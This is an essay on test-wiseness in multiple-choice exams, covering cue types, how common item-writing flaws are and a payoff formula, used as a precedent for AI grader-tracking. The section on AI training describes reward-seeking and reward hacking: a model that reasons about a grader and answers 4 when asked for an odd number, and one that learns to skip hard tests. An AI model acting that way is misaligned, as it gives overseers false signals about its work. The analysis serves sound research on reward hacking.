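# Test-wiseness in exams as a precedent for AI systems that track their graders

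## What test-wiseness is and why it bears on AI training

Test-wiseness is the ability to use the features and format of a test, or the testing situation, to score higher than knowledge of the subject alone would allow. For example, a pupil may notice that her teacher's right answers tend to be the longest and pick the longest when she is stuck. Educational psychologists have studied the skill since the middle of the twentieth century, under names including "test sophistication" and "testmanship", mostly because it interfered with what they wanted to measure. Their findings are now also relevant to AI training. Developers train AI models by scoring their outputs, and some researchers worry that a model trained this way will learn to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task. Students have worked under imperfect graders for much longer, and researchers have recorded what those students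 learned.

### A flawed question and its parts

A multiple-choice item consists of a stem, which poses the question, and a set of options. One option, the key, earns the mark. The rest are distractors, wrong answers that should look plausible to someone who does not know the subject. The following item comes from a test that Allan built in 1992 to measure test-wiseness in learners of English. Tsuchihira (2008), in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*, used it with Japanese university students. The stem asks what Charles Dickens's book "Hard Times" is about, and the options, slightly shortened, are:

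- (a) international finance today
- (b) life in the twentieth century
- (c) a strong man's adventures
- (d) a factory worker's difficult life

Someone who hasn't read the novel can still choose (d), because "difficult" means "hard". The match between the two words is a cue, a feature of the item that points to the correct answer but is unrelated to the knowledge being tested. Allan included it deliberately, but in an ordinary exam it would be an item-writing flaw, a breach of the accepted rules for writing questions.

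The harm is that people draw wrong conclusions from the mark. The measurement specialist Popham says an achievement test exists to support an inference about where a student stands in some domain of knowledge or skill. The student who has read Dickens and the one who spots the synonym get the same mark for (d), but the inference holds only for the first. The resulting score differences are called construct-irrelevant variance, where the "construct" is whatever the test maker wants to measure and the "variance" is the spread of scores among test takers. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, apply the term to every source of score differences other than the intended construct, including fatigue and anxiety. They want test makers to remove such influences through test design, for instance by eliminating cues, or to control for them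 statistically.

### From Thorndike to the 1965 definition

According to Nguyen's *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (2003), Lee Cronbach suggested in 1946 that some examinees acquire a systematic way of taking tests that raises their scores above what their knowledge alone would earn. The usual starting point, though, is a 1951 chapter in which the psychologist Robert Thorndike classified the reasons people's test scores differ. Cronbach's version of the scheme, which Kyllonen and Kell reproduce, classes each influence on scores as lasting or temporary, and as general or specific. For example, poor health on the day is temporary and general, while a lapse of attention on a single question is temporary and specific. Thorndike put test-wiseness among the lasting, general influences, next to the ability to understand instructions, and thought both "likely to enter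 into any test score, whether we want them to or not".

Temporary influences make test scores unstable but tend to cancel out with enough testing, whereas a lasting trait unrelated to the subject does not. A test-wise student comes out ahead repeatedly, so her scores look reliable while misrepresenting what she knows. Thorndike called this "systematic invalid variance" (quoted in Yang, 2000, *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*). He expected to find it in many kinds of test, especially badly constructed ones.

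Yang credits Gibb with the first empirical study of test-wiseness, in 1964. Gibb built a scale to measure it and defined it as the ability to react profitably to "secondary cues" in a test. A year later Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel published the definition that most later authors have repeated. They defined test-wiseness as a person's capacity to use the characteristics and formats of a test, or of the situation in which she takes it, to get a high score, and called it "logically independent" of her knowledge of the subject. This definition is much wider than Gibb's because it doesn't depend on flaws in the test. It includes a student who budgets her time well on a perfectly built exam.

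### The 1965 taxonomy

Millman, Bishop and Ebel also outlined test-wise strategies, and researchers have used their outline as a blueprint ever since. It mainly separates strategies that work whoever wrote the test from strategies that depend on the test's maker or purpose. The last column below follows Yang, who sorts the strategies by whether they keep a student from losing marks or gain her marks beyond what she would earn from what she knows for certain.

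| Strategy | Depends on the test maker? | Typical advice | Effect on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using time | No | Work quickly but accurately; keep to a schedule; mark skipped items and return to them | Saves marks |
| Avoiding errors | No | Read directions and questions closely; check every answer | Saves marks |
| Guessing | No | Guess whenever the scoring rule makes it profitable | Wins extra marks |
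| Deduction | No | Discard options that cannot be right; use information from other items | Wins extra marks |
| Considering the maker's intent | Yes | Answer as the maker intended; adopt the expected level of sophistication | Saves marks |
| Using cues | Yes | Exploit the maker's habits, such as a longer key or a favourite position for it | Wins extra marks |

Students can sometimes find the right answer by deduction. Another item in Allan's test asks why the Karamajong tribesmen were easily frightened by soldiers. Three of the four options, "not warlike", "non-aggressive" and "peace-loving", mean the same thing. Only one option can be correct, so the answer must be the fourth, "unarmed". A later item offers "threatened by soldiers" among several descriptions of the tribesmen, and the stem of the earlier item nearly gives that answer away. The student only needs to know that each item has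 a single right answer, and doesn't need to know anything about the examiner.

The advice on guessing is arithmetic. Suppose an item has *k* options, a right answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer costs 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark, which is the standard "correction for guessing". A blind guess then has an expected value of

1/*k* − ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (1/(*k* − 1)) = 0.

If a four-option question carries a penalty of 1/3 of a mark for a wrong answer, a student who can rule out one option expects to gain 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a mark by guessing among the rest. If she can rule out two, she expects to gain 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3. This is the reason for the outline's advice to guess even under a penalty, provided one has eliminated enough options. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, she should never leave a blank.

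The maker-dependent strategies are the ones that bear on AI training. Good time-keeping helps under any examiner and reveals little about what learners absorb from being graded. But students have to learn a maker's habits, and Yang describes these strategies as useful to people who know how makers behave from past tests of similar purpose and format. The original list of cues refers to the maker as a person, with entries such as "He makes it longer (shorter) than the incorrect options".

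A student can use cues without thinking about who wrote the question or why. For example, she can follow "Choose the longest option", which is a cue rule, a learned rule that exploits one kind of cue. Considering intent requires something closer to an examiner model, a learned picture of how the person or system that sets or marks the test behaves, which lets her predict cues she has not yet met. Considering intent need not be dishonest. A physics undergraduate who finds a question about the conservation of mass in a school chemistry paper knows that the law is, strictly, an approximation, but she also knows which answer the examiner wants and should give it.

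Millman, Bishop and Ebel listed the long key, the favoured position and similar clues under the "idiosyncrasies" of the test constructor, but that word is questionable because most people who write questions may share these habits. A rule that exploits one teacher's quirk stops working when the class gets a new teacher, whereas a student can use it for the rest of her education if most question writers have the same quirk. The outline could not settle which is the case, because that is an empirical question. There is at least some reason to doubt that test makers choose their habits. In *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) gave seventh-graders a test of deliberately faulty items and asked them about their answers. The students were quite proficient at using secondary clues, while the teachers' comments suggested that they did not know they were supplying any. People who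 do not know they have a habit are unlikely to correct it, and many of them could have the same one.

### Cheating, coaching, guessing and partial knowledge

Test-wiseness is better kept separate from cheating. A test-wise student breaks no rule of the exam. She uses what is openly available to her, such as the wording, the layout, the marking scheme and her memory of earlier papers. A student who copies from her neighbour also exploits the testing situation to score above her knowledge, so on a loose reading of the 1965 definition she would count as test-wise too. Some authors have not separated the two. Nguyen quotes a definition from 1970 on which the test-wise raise their scores "by evasion of some of the standard requirements", and reprints a 1996 checklist of strategies that includes both looking at a neighbour's answers and working at a sensible pace.

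Coaching may teach test-wiseness as well as the subject itself, so a rise in scores after coaching is weak evidence of test-wiseness unless someone has checked what the course taught. Pike's (1978) review for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), *Short-Term Instruction, Testwiseness, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, accordingly treated studies of short courses for the SAT (the American college admissions test) and studies of test-wiseness as separate but related bodies of work. In a 1975 paper that Nguyen cites, Woodley held that test experience alone, without coaching, can change a person's test-wiseness.

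A student with neither knowledge nor a cue can only guess blindly, which on four-option items earns a quarter of the marks on average. Test-wiseness shows only in what a student gains beyond that, or in how well she judges when a guess is worth making.

Partial knowledge, which is enough to rule out some options but not to settle an item, is much harder to separate from test-wiseness. In the Dickens item, a student who knows only that Dickens was a Victorian can rule out life in the twentieth century. She is judging that option by its content, whereas a cue lets her judge options by their form, but in practice the same student does both on the same question. Rogers and Bateson, who studied school-leavers in British Columbia in 1991, concluded that cue strategies work well only in combination with some partial knowledge, and that students who have both do better on flawed items than students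 who have only one. Nguyen argues that even the 1965 paper's advice to eliminate options one knows to be wrong presupposes some knowledge. The "logical independence" of test-wiseness from knowledge is a sound conceptual distinction but a poor description of how students answer questions.

### Error or fair skill

Researchers have never agreed on whether test-wiseness is a source of error in test scores or a skill students should have. Gibb saw it as a source of error because it gives students credit for knowledge they don't have. Diamond and Evans made this explicit in 1972, when they defined it as an ability to obtain credit on items with extraneous clues "without knowledge of the subject matter".

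Pike took nearly the opposite view, defining test-wiseness, in a passage Nguyen quotes, as the set of skills and knowledge about test-taking that lets people display their abilities "to their best advantage". Citing Ebel, a co-author of the 1965 paper, Pike regarded too little test-wiseness as a larger source of error than too much. On this view, the student to worry about is the one who knows the material but misreads the directions or runs out of time with ten easy questions left.

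The two camps are largely looking at different rows of the table. Careful reading and time management bring a score up to what the student knows, while using cues can raise it above that level. A single class may have some scores that are too low and others that are too high. Teaching everyone to manage their time would make the scores more accurate, but teaching everyone the length rule would not. Whether Ebel's claim about the size of these errors holds must depend on the test. On an exam without usable cues, students can gain few unearned marks, so the marks lost through poor test-taking will outweigh them. On a carelessly written classroom quiz, the unearned marks could easily outweigh the lost ones.

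The disagreement also affects the remedy. Nguyen, following a 1979 review by Sarnacki, distinguishes researchers who see test-wiseness as a product of faulty tests from those who see it as a lasting trait of the person. Better questions should get rid of it if faulty tests produce it, but if it is a trait, a student who loses one cue will look for another. Thorndike's remarks support both views, since he called the factor persistent and also expected it to matter most on poor tests.

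### Grader-tracking in AI training

In reinforcement learning, a standard method for training AI models, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be an answer key, a program that runs tests on code, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human judgements. Grader-tracking means basing behaviour on a representation of what the grader rewards instead of on the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call nearly the same thing reward-seeking. In their example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, while stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones; the model reasons about the grader and returns 4. They distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is scoring well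 by a route the designers did not intend. A model that has learned always to skip difficult software tests is reward hacking, but it may be following a fixed habit without representing a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and argues that neighbouring motivations are at least comparably plausible. Good behaviour in training does not show whether a model pursues the grader's judgement or the intended goal, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the designers intended.

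Exam marks have the same ambiguity, as the two students who chose (d) show. The habit of skipping tests resembles a cue rule, and the answer of 4 resembles the work of an examiner model. The worry is that training could move an AI from such habits to a model of its graders. Many graders score an AI during training, and if their flaws favor the same things, learning what graders reward may raise its scores with all of them, while a trick fitted to one grader would work only on that one. Students similarly take years of exams from dozens of examiners, who may well make the same mistakes. For students, the question is whether these shared flaws produce a general skill of exploiting them, which works even on an examiner they have never met, or only separate tricks that each work as long as a particular flaw recurs.

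## The flaws that recur across exams, and why they recur

For decades, educators have collected common mistakes in exam questions. One widely used rubric lists 19 item-writing flaws. Tarrant and colleagues applied it to nursing exams in 2006, and *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-line definition of each flaw. Some flaws, such as a vague or rambling stem, only confuse people, while others give cues to the answer. The sample questions below are invented.

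### Eight cues

**The longest option is correct.** In a question about why bakers leave dough to rest before baking it, three options might be "to cool it", "to dry it" and "to thicken the crust". The fourth is "to give the yeast time to produce carbon dioxide, which makes the dough rise if the room is warm enough". The writer added the details about gas and temperature so that nobody could dispute the answer. A student who knows nothing about baking picks the fourth option, reasoning that nobody takes such trouble over a wrong answer.

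**Only the correct answer fits the stem's grammar.** Suppose the stem is "The largest living bird is an" and the options are condor, ostrich, swan and pelican. The writer had "ostrich" in mind while typing the stem and never checked the other three options against it. The student sees that only "ostrich" can follow "an".

**The key repeats a word from the stem.** An example is "What does a seismograph record?" with the options rainfall, wind speed, seismic waves and tides. The writer used the natural technical term in both places, so a student can find the key by matching "seismic" to "seismograph." In the Dickens item from Allan's test, the clue was a synonym, which the 19-flaw rubric lists separately as a logical cue. Computer-generated questions can also repeat words. *Modeling of Item-Difficulty for Ontology-based MCQs* (2016) describes questions that a program assembled from a structured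 store of concepts. One had the word "string" in both stem and key, which the researchers blamed, along with a second overlap between stem and options, for making the item easier than they had predicted.

**The distractors contain absolute terms.** Suppose a question asks which statement about antibiotics is true:

- (a) They always cure an infection.
- (b) They never cause side effects.
- (c) They can kill some bacteria.
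- (d) All doctors prescribe them for colds.

The question writer needed three statements that were certain to be false, and "always", "never" and "all" make almost any claim false. The student knows that a single exception would make (a), (b) or (d) false, while (c) needs only one example to be true. Ruling out options that contain these words is less useful in mathematics, where many true statements contain "always".

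**Some distractors are absurd.** Suppose the options for "In which year did the Second World War end in Europe?" are 1066, 1943, 1945 and 2001. The writer needed three distractors but had only one decent one, so filled the gaps with two dates that almost anyone can discard. This raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in four to one in two. Using this cue takes a little knowledge, so it lies close to the border between test-wiseness and partial knowledge.

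**Near-synonyms rule each other out.** A question asks what the air in a balloon does as it warms, and offers "shrink", "contract", "expand" and "freeze". The writer ran out of ideas and gave one wrong answer twice. The student rules out both "shrink" and "contract", as in the Karamajong item. Opposites also help. A student who sees both "contract" and "expand" may suspect that one is the answer and that the writer added the other as its opposite.

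**The key shares the most elements with the other options.** This is called convergence. "Which two substances do plants combine to make sugar?"

- (a) water and carbon dioxide
- (b) water and oxygen
- (c) nitrogen and carbon dioxide
- (d) water and helium

Water appears in three options, carbon dioxide in two and everything else in one. The question writer started with the correct pair and made each distractor by replacing half of it. The student works backwards and picks the option that combines the most common parts.

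Convergence conflicts with another popular rule, "pick the odd one out". *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests for evaluating AI models. It gives an example with four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Someone who sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Someone else might choose it after guessing that the missing question is about recycling. Balepur and colleagues treat only the first route as a problem, since the second person has in effect worked out the question and answered it.

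**One question gives away the answer to another.** Suppose question 4 asks who discovered penicillin and offers Curie, Fleming, Koch and Pasteur. Question 17 begins "After Fleming noticed that penicillin had killed the bacteria in his dish". The writer needed Fleming's name to set up the later question, but a student who reads it can turn back and correct her answer to question 4. Each question is fine by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will miss the clue. The 19-flaw rubric has no entry for this flaw, and flaw counts based on single questions leave it out.

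### How common the flaws are

Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, analysed 1,925 exam questions given to third-year veterinary students at Kansas State University over a full academic year. Fifty clinical teachers had written the questions for 46 exams in 16 courses. Of these questions, 1,689 were multiple-choice and the rest were true/false. Two of the researchers, both trained in writing exam questions, independently checked every question for 14 flaws and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

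They found no flaw in 554 questions, or 28.8%. Another 33.9% had one flaw and 37.3% had more than one. The most common flaw was an awkward stem, in 29.4% of the multiple-choice items, but it doesn't favour any option, so a student can't use it to find the key. The table shows the flaws that work as cues, alongside figures for the 271 questions on which Moore and colleagues tested their software. Students wrote the chemistry and statistics questions in that set, and the computer science, humanities and healthcare questions came from online courses. The last column gives the human experts' figures, rounded.

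| Flaw | Veterinary exams (1,682 items) | Five-subject set (271 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible distractors | 22.9% | 11% |
| Key is the longest option | 20.6% | 22% |
| Grammatical clue | 15.4% (repeated words included) | 2% |
| Word repeated in stem and key | Included above | 5% |
| Absolute terms | 5.9% | 9% |
| Convergence | No separate count | 7% |

The figures for long keys agree closely, but they are hard to interpret. By chance, the key would be the longest option in a quarter of four-option items and a fifth of five-option items, and the veterinary exams mixed the two. So the 20.6% does not show that these teachers lengthened their keys. The figures also depend on what a rater calls "longest". In chemistry and statistics, the experts behind the five-subject set flagged a key only if the next-longest option was less than about 80% of its length, and they flagged 8 items out of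 100. In the other three subjects, one extra character was enough, and they flagged 51 out of 171. A student would want to know how often a conspicuously long option is right, which requires counting the long distractors as well.

Other counts of flaws also vary with the method used. *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (2023) compared three ways of finding flaws in the same questions. Human raters most often flagged implausible distractors, a rule-based program most often flagged convergence, and the language model GPT-4 most often flagged unclear wording.

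Students' answers give a less subjective measure of bad distractors. In *Nonfunctional distractor analysis*, Sajjad, Iltaf and Khan (2020) studied a 181-question exam at a medical college in Rawalpindi and found that 205 of its 649 distractors, nearly a third, were each chosen by fewer than 5% of examinees. They then looked for the cause in the 112 questions with at least one such distractor. Eighteen had irrelevant distractors or too few possible ones, fourteen had logical cues, eleven had linguistic cues, and two repeated a distractor, which is the nearest count to the near-synonym cue. They found no writing flaw in 23 of the 112, so a distractor can fail simply because the class knows the material.

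### What the flaws did to the veterinary exams

Rush and colleagues also compared the flaws with the students' results. On average, students answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. For each question, the university computed a discrimination index, the share of correct answers among the top 27% of students on that exam minus the share among the bottom 27%. The average index was 0.18, just below the 0.20 or so that examiners aim for.

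Students got about 95% of answers right on questions with implausible distractors and 80.1% on questions without them, and the discrimination index was 0.09 instead of 0.20. Part of the drop in the index follows from the questions being easier. If only 5% of a class misses a question, the index cannot exceed 0.185, even if all of those students are in the bottom 27%, because 81.5% of that group still answers correctly. In the researchers' statistical model, a question with implausible distractors had an 81% chance of being both easy and poor at separating students, compared with 32% for a question without them.

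Questions with "all of the above" as an option were also less likely to be hard and to separate strong students from weak ones. The option is itself a cue, because a student who recognises two true statements can choose it without judging the third. But questions whose options were a series of true-or-false statements were more likely to be hard and discriminating, even though the guidelines discourage that format.

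Long correct answers, grammatical clues and absolute terms had no significant effect in the final models. This is weak evidence that students ignored them, because a class that already knows most of the answers has few questions left on which a cue could help. Rush and colleagues had also expected a smaller effect than in earlier research because their students averaged 7.2 years in higher education. The result does show that counting flaws cannot replace measuring their effect on scores. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) similarly notes that removing a flaw changes the item but is not by itself evidence of better measurement.

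### Why different writers make the same mistakes

The veterinary totals pool all 50 question writers, so a few careless ones could account for many of the flaws. But high rates also appear elsewhere. Rush and colleagues found at least one flaw in 71.2% of their questions, and they compare this with published figures of 46–77% in nursing, 75% in accounting and 46–68% in medical education. Those totals include flaws that don't hint at the answer, and different raters count differently, so they show only that poor questions are common in many places. We can expect the *same* cues in many places because question writers everywhere face the same task.

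Exam writers have to defend the key, because a student who loses a mark may argue that it is incomplete or that another option is also right. Nobody complains that a wrong option was too obviously wrong. Rush and colleagues, drawing on earlier guidelines, report that both novice and experienced writers lengthen the key to make it indisputable. Writers probably use absolute terms in distractors for a similar reason, since "always" makes a distractor harder to defend as true, just as a qualification makes the key harder to dispute. If so, a student who learns to favour hedged statements is exploiting a precaution that any sensible examiner might take.

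Distractors also get less of the writer's time. Experts estimate that writing one good multiple-choice question takes 20 to 60 minutes, and thinking of plausible mistakes is the hard part. Many exams require the same number of options for every question. A writer who has two good distractors but needs four will invent two more, and these are often absurd or repeat an idea already used in the question. The extra options may not improve the exam. In the veterinary data, the average discrimination index was 0.182 for questions with three distractors and 0.186 for questions with four.

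The order in which teachers write the parts of a question can explain the remaining cues, although this is inferred from the task, not observed in these studies. A teacher usually starts with a fact, turns it into a stem and a key, and then adds the distractors. The stem and key agree in grammar and share vocabulary because they began as one sentence. Convergence follows when the teacher makes distractors plausible by altering the key slightly, which is good practice for catching students who know half the answer.

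Carter's study suggested that question writers miss cues their students can see. A teacher who rereads her question already knows the answer, so she checks whether the keyed answer is correct. A student who doesn't know the answer has only the wording to go on, so he compares the options with one another. Carter's test was full of deliberate faults, so it shows what twelve- and thirteen-year-olds can detect, but not how often ordinary quizzes contain such faults.

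Knowing about a flaw does seem to help question writers avoid it. The veterinary teachers showed no preference for any answer position, and Rush and colleagues say that most of them knew about position bias and ordered their options alphabetically or numerically. Sajjad and colleagues found few flaws within the options, such as uneven length, and suggest that their college's training and its review of questions before exams may explain this. Both explanations are after the fact, since neither study compared writers who knew about a cue with writers who did not.

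### Correct answers are more common in print

Some regularities may be invisible to both students and teachers. For example, a question might offer the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. Paris comes up far more often in writing than the other two. If examiners tend to ask about prominent things and use obscure ones as distractors, a person who never saw the question could do better than chance by choosing Paris.

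Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this on university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and on a public set of science questions. They combined each question's options, without the stem, and retrieved the five most similar Wikipedia passages. They then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

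Choosing that option beat random guessing on all four sets of human-written questions, by between 0.9 and 9.0 percentage points. The smallest gain was on the three-option biopsychology questions, where the researchers found no significant difference in prevalence. The largest was on the public science set, written by crowdworkers who were generally not experts in the subject. The pattern was similar in textbooks and Wikipedia but did not appear in a much broader collection that included news articles and forum threads, so the effect depends on which texts one counts.

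People showed no sign of being able to use this cue. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 volunteers which option in each set the most people would recognise. The volunteers' choices did not favour the more prevalent options, and in some sets they favoured the less prevalent ones. Students also did no better on exam questions whose correct answer was more prevalent. One possible reason is that people seldom write down what everybody knows. The researchers cite an earlier finding that "green banana" appears in books far more often than "yellow banana". They are concerned that language models, which learn from large text collections, could have an advantage over human examinees on such questions.

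### Machine-written questions

If the task causes the mistakes, a machine given the same task may make them too. Language models have also learned from much human writing, and Moore and colleagues note that model-written questions often mirror the errors in human ones. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a report from data science courses, includes a model-written question with a key much longer than its distractors and another in which every distractor contained a negation and the key did not. About two-thirds of the generated questions failed to meet the authors' objectives for various reasons, including factual errors.

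The best evidence that different models leave similar cues comes from questions about invented concepts. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four families invent concepts in 17 academic subjects and write four-option questions about them. Other models then answered the questions with the options shuffled. Knowledge could not settle these questions, so the expected score was 25%. The answering models averaged 54% when the model writing the question did so directly. They averaged 86% when it first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on that, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

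Length was part of the reason. For most of the models that wrote questions, the key was the longest option in more than half of the paragraph-based questions, but it had only a slight tendency to be longest in the direct questions. This suggests that a model working from a source packs its details into the key, much as a teacher might when writing from a textbook. But always choosing the longest option would not have produced 86%, and neither would choosing the option whose text was most predictable to a model. Zhou and colleagues also tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so whatever else the models were using was not obvious to human readers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the exact scores may not hold for current ones.

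Machines can also introduce cues that human writers tend to avoid. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tens of thousands of English questions for American schools. In fill-in-the-blank questions, the words before the gap often gave the answer away, as in "badge of ___". Chen and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to write familiar phrases, whose last word is easy to predict from the rest. Their automated evaluator rated such questions as too easy, but no students took them, so nobody has measured how many marks students gain from the cue.

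Using a model to repair old questions can replace one flaw with another. Balepur and colleagues examined MMLU-Pro, a revision of a popular AI benchmark that added model-written distractors to make it harder. Scores fell as intended, but the revision also introduced implausible distractors and questions with more than one correct answer. Across the 12 benchmarks they audited, flaws were more common in questions produced by automatic methods or crowdworkers than in exams that educators designed.

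Many schools could now use the same generator, which might make the flaws in their exams more alike. Teachers share some habits but differ in subject, training and temperament, whereas a single model that tends to write long keys would do so for every school that used it. Two findings make this plausible. Zhou's models could guess each other's keys, even when the models came from different companies, and Zotos and colleagues found that five models wrote distractors that were more like one another's than like those written by people.

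In the same study by Zotos and colleagues, however, the benefit of choosing the most prevalent option depended on which model wrote the distractors. With three Qwen models, this rule usually beat chance, by as much as 14 points. With Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it did about as well as chance or worse, falling 5.6 points below it in one case. A student who had learned the rule on one model's questions could lose marks on another's. The gain also varied among the Qwen models. On the immunopharmacology questions, it was 11.2 points with the smallest model and slightly negative with the largest.

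A shared generator is also easier to correct than all the teachers who write exams. Chen and colleagues instructed theirs to keep the options within 20% of one another in length, and a company could give such an instruction once for all its customers. Schools may write different prompts and teachers may edit the results, which would make the flaws less uniform again. It therefore remains an inference that a shared generator makes exams more alike in their flaws. To test it, the same raters would have to count the flaws in exams from schools that share a generator and in exams from schools whose teachers write their own, and none of these studies did that.

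## When a flaw pays: prevalence, cue validity and what the student already knows

The number of marks a student can expect to gain from a cue depends on how often the cue appears, how often it is right and how much the student already knows. A cue doesn't help on a question the student can already answer, or if it is right no more often than a blind guess. A short formula combines these three factors. The worked examples use invented numbers only to illustrate the arithmetic.

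### The payoff formula

Suppose a student knows the answers to a share *K* of the questions on an exam. A share *P* of the questions carry a cue, and each question has *N* options. The cue validity *V* is the share of cued questions on which the cue points to the key. When the student doesn't know an answer, she follows the cue if there is one and otherwise guesses blindly. Compared with guessing blindly every time, she can expect to raise her share of correct answers by

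(1 − *K*) × *P* × (*V* − 1/*N*).

Here 1 − *K* is the share of questions she doesn't know, *P* is the chance that such a question has a cue, and *V* − 1/*N* is the cue's advantage over a blind guess. The formula assumes that cues are equally common on questions she knows and questions she doesn't. If they cluster on easy questions, the gain is smaller.

A student who knows 60% of the answers on a 100-question exam with four options per question can expect 70 marks if she guesses blindly on the rest, 60 from knowledge and 10 from luck. Suppose a fifth of the questions carry a cue that is right 80% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. Using the cue gains her 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.044, or 4.4 marks, which brings her to 74.4. A classmate who knows 90% of the answers gains only 1.1 marks, moving from 92.5 to 93.6. The gap between them shrinks from 22.5 marks to 19.2, so a cue that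 everyone uses makes the exam worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

Rush and colleagues report that 20.6% of questions had a long key. That share is *P* × *V*, so it doesn't give either number separately. Suppose all their questions had four options. If one option stood out as longest only when it was the key, then *P* is 0.206, *V* is 1, and the cue adds about 0.15 of a mark per unknown question. But if one option stood out on 82.4% of the questions and was the key on a quarter of those, the share would still be 20.6% and the cue would add nothing.

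### What partial knowledge does to the gain

Partial knowledge raises the score a student would get without the cue. Suppose the first student can rule out one distractor on every question she doesn't know. She now guesses right a third of the time, so the cue's advantage falls from 0.55 to 0.47, and she gains 3.7 marks from it instead of 4.4. If she can rule out two, she gains 2.4 marks. She would do slightly better in both cases, because she can ignore a cue that points to an option she has ruled out. If the misleading cues are spread evenly over the distractors, she gains 3.9 marks when she can rule out one and 2.9 when she can rule out two.

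A weak cue can lower a student's score. If she has narrowed a question to two options, she has a 50% chance of guessing right. If she follows a cue that is right 35% of the time, she loses 0.15 of a mark on average.

This seems to conflict with Rogers and Bateson's finding that cues work well only in combination with partial knowledge. The explanation may be that many cues narrow the choice without picking a single option. In a listening question that Yang used, a woman in a queue doubts that any tickets will be left and expects to go to the second show. Two of the four options are opposites: they will have to go to a later show, or they won't have to wait much longer. A student who notices only that these two are opposites still has to choose between them, and catching "I doubt it" would be enough to choose correctly.

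Partial knowledge can increase the gain from a cue like this. Suppose one of the two opposites is always right. The cue then raises the chance of a student with no knowledge from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. A student who can rule out one distractor starts with a chance of 1/3. If that distractor is the wrong opposite, the cue makes her certain of the answer. If it is one of the other two, the cue raises her chance to 1/2. Her average gain is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the student who knows nothing. So a cue that picks out one option helps most when the student knows nothing about the question, but a cue that only rules out some options can help more when she knows a little.

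### Learning a weak cue takes several exams

The formula gives the gain for a student who already knows the rule, perhaps from a friend or a coaching book. A student who has to work the rule out from marked exams first needs enough evidence to tell a real cue from luck.

Suppose a cue on four-option questions is right 35% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance. In an exam with 20 cued questions, it will be right seven times on average instead of five. The standard error, which measures how far such a percentage typically strays by luck, is about 9.7 percentage points for 20 questions, so the cue is only about one standard error above chance. A feature unrelated to the key would be right seven or more times in about 21% of such exams. A student who considers ten useless features can therefore expect about two of them to look at least as good as the real cue.

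After 100 cued questions, the standard error falls to 4.3 points, and the cue's success rate is about 2.3 standard errors above chance. A useless feature would do this well less than 2% of the time. But if each exam has only 20 cued questions, the student needs five exams that share the flaw, with the cue pointing the same way in each. If each examiner has a different quirk, she has only 20 questions from which to learn each one. Even if she guesses one quirk correctly, it will do no better than chance on the next examiner's paper.

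But a student can learn a strong cue from a single exam. A cue that is right 80% of the time will be right on about 16 of 20 questions, nearly six standard errors above chance. If the cue is one teacher's habit, it can earn the student marks for as long as that teacher sets the exams. Pooling evidence across examiners matters most for weak cues, which add few marks. In the example of the student who knows 60% of the answers, a cue that is right 35% of the time adds 0.8 marks per exam, so it is worth learning only if the student will take many exams that share it.

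### Cue rules and examiner models

A cue rule such as "choose the longest option" can help students in other exams that share the same flaw. It helps in both history and biology if the writers of both exams tend to make the correct answer the longest, but it is useless once an editor has made all the options the same length.

An examiner model also generalises across different cues that have the same cause. Suppose a student realises that question writers word the key to head off complaints. She can then expect keys to be long, to include qualifications such as "in most adults" and to avoid words like "always". If an editor evens out the lengths, she can still look for the cautious option, whereas a student who had learned only the length rule would need to find a new cue.

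An examiner model also lets a student combine evidence from different cues, much as shared flaws let her combine evidence from different exams. Suppose five kinds of cue each appear on four questions per exam, and each is right 35% of the time. If she tracks them separately, after five exams she has only 20 examples of each, and each cue's success rate is about one standard error above chance. If she suspects that all five come from the writer's caution, she can test that idea on all 100 questions.

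A model of the examiner has no advantage over a list of cue rules if the cues have unrelated causes. Knowing that a writer protects the correct answer from complaints doesn't help a student predict which distractors will clash with the grammar of the stem. In this case, a student may even use the model to infer new cues that turn out to be worthless. The model is also unnecessary if one cause always produces the same cue, because the student can earn the same marks with less thought by following a simple rule. High marks alone therefore can't show whether a student has learned the model or the rule. Showing that would require a test that leaves out the familiar cue but includes another cue with the same cause.

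### Flaws that made medical exams harder

The formula covers only flaws that give away the answer, but many flaws make questions harder instead. In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, Downing (2005) studied four exams taken by first- and second-year students at an American medical school. Three judges, who did not know how students had performed on each question, checked 219 five-option questions against 31 writing principles and classed 100 as flawed. Downing then scored the flawed and unflawed questions as separate exams, using pass marks that the teachers had set in advance by judging each question.

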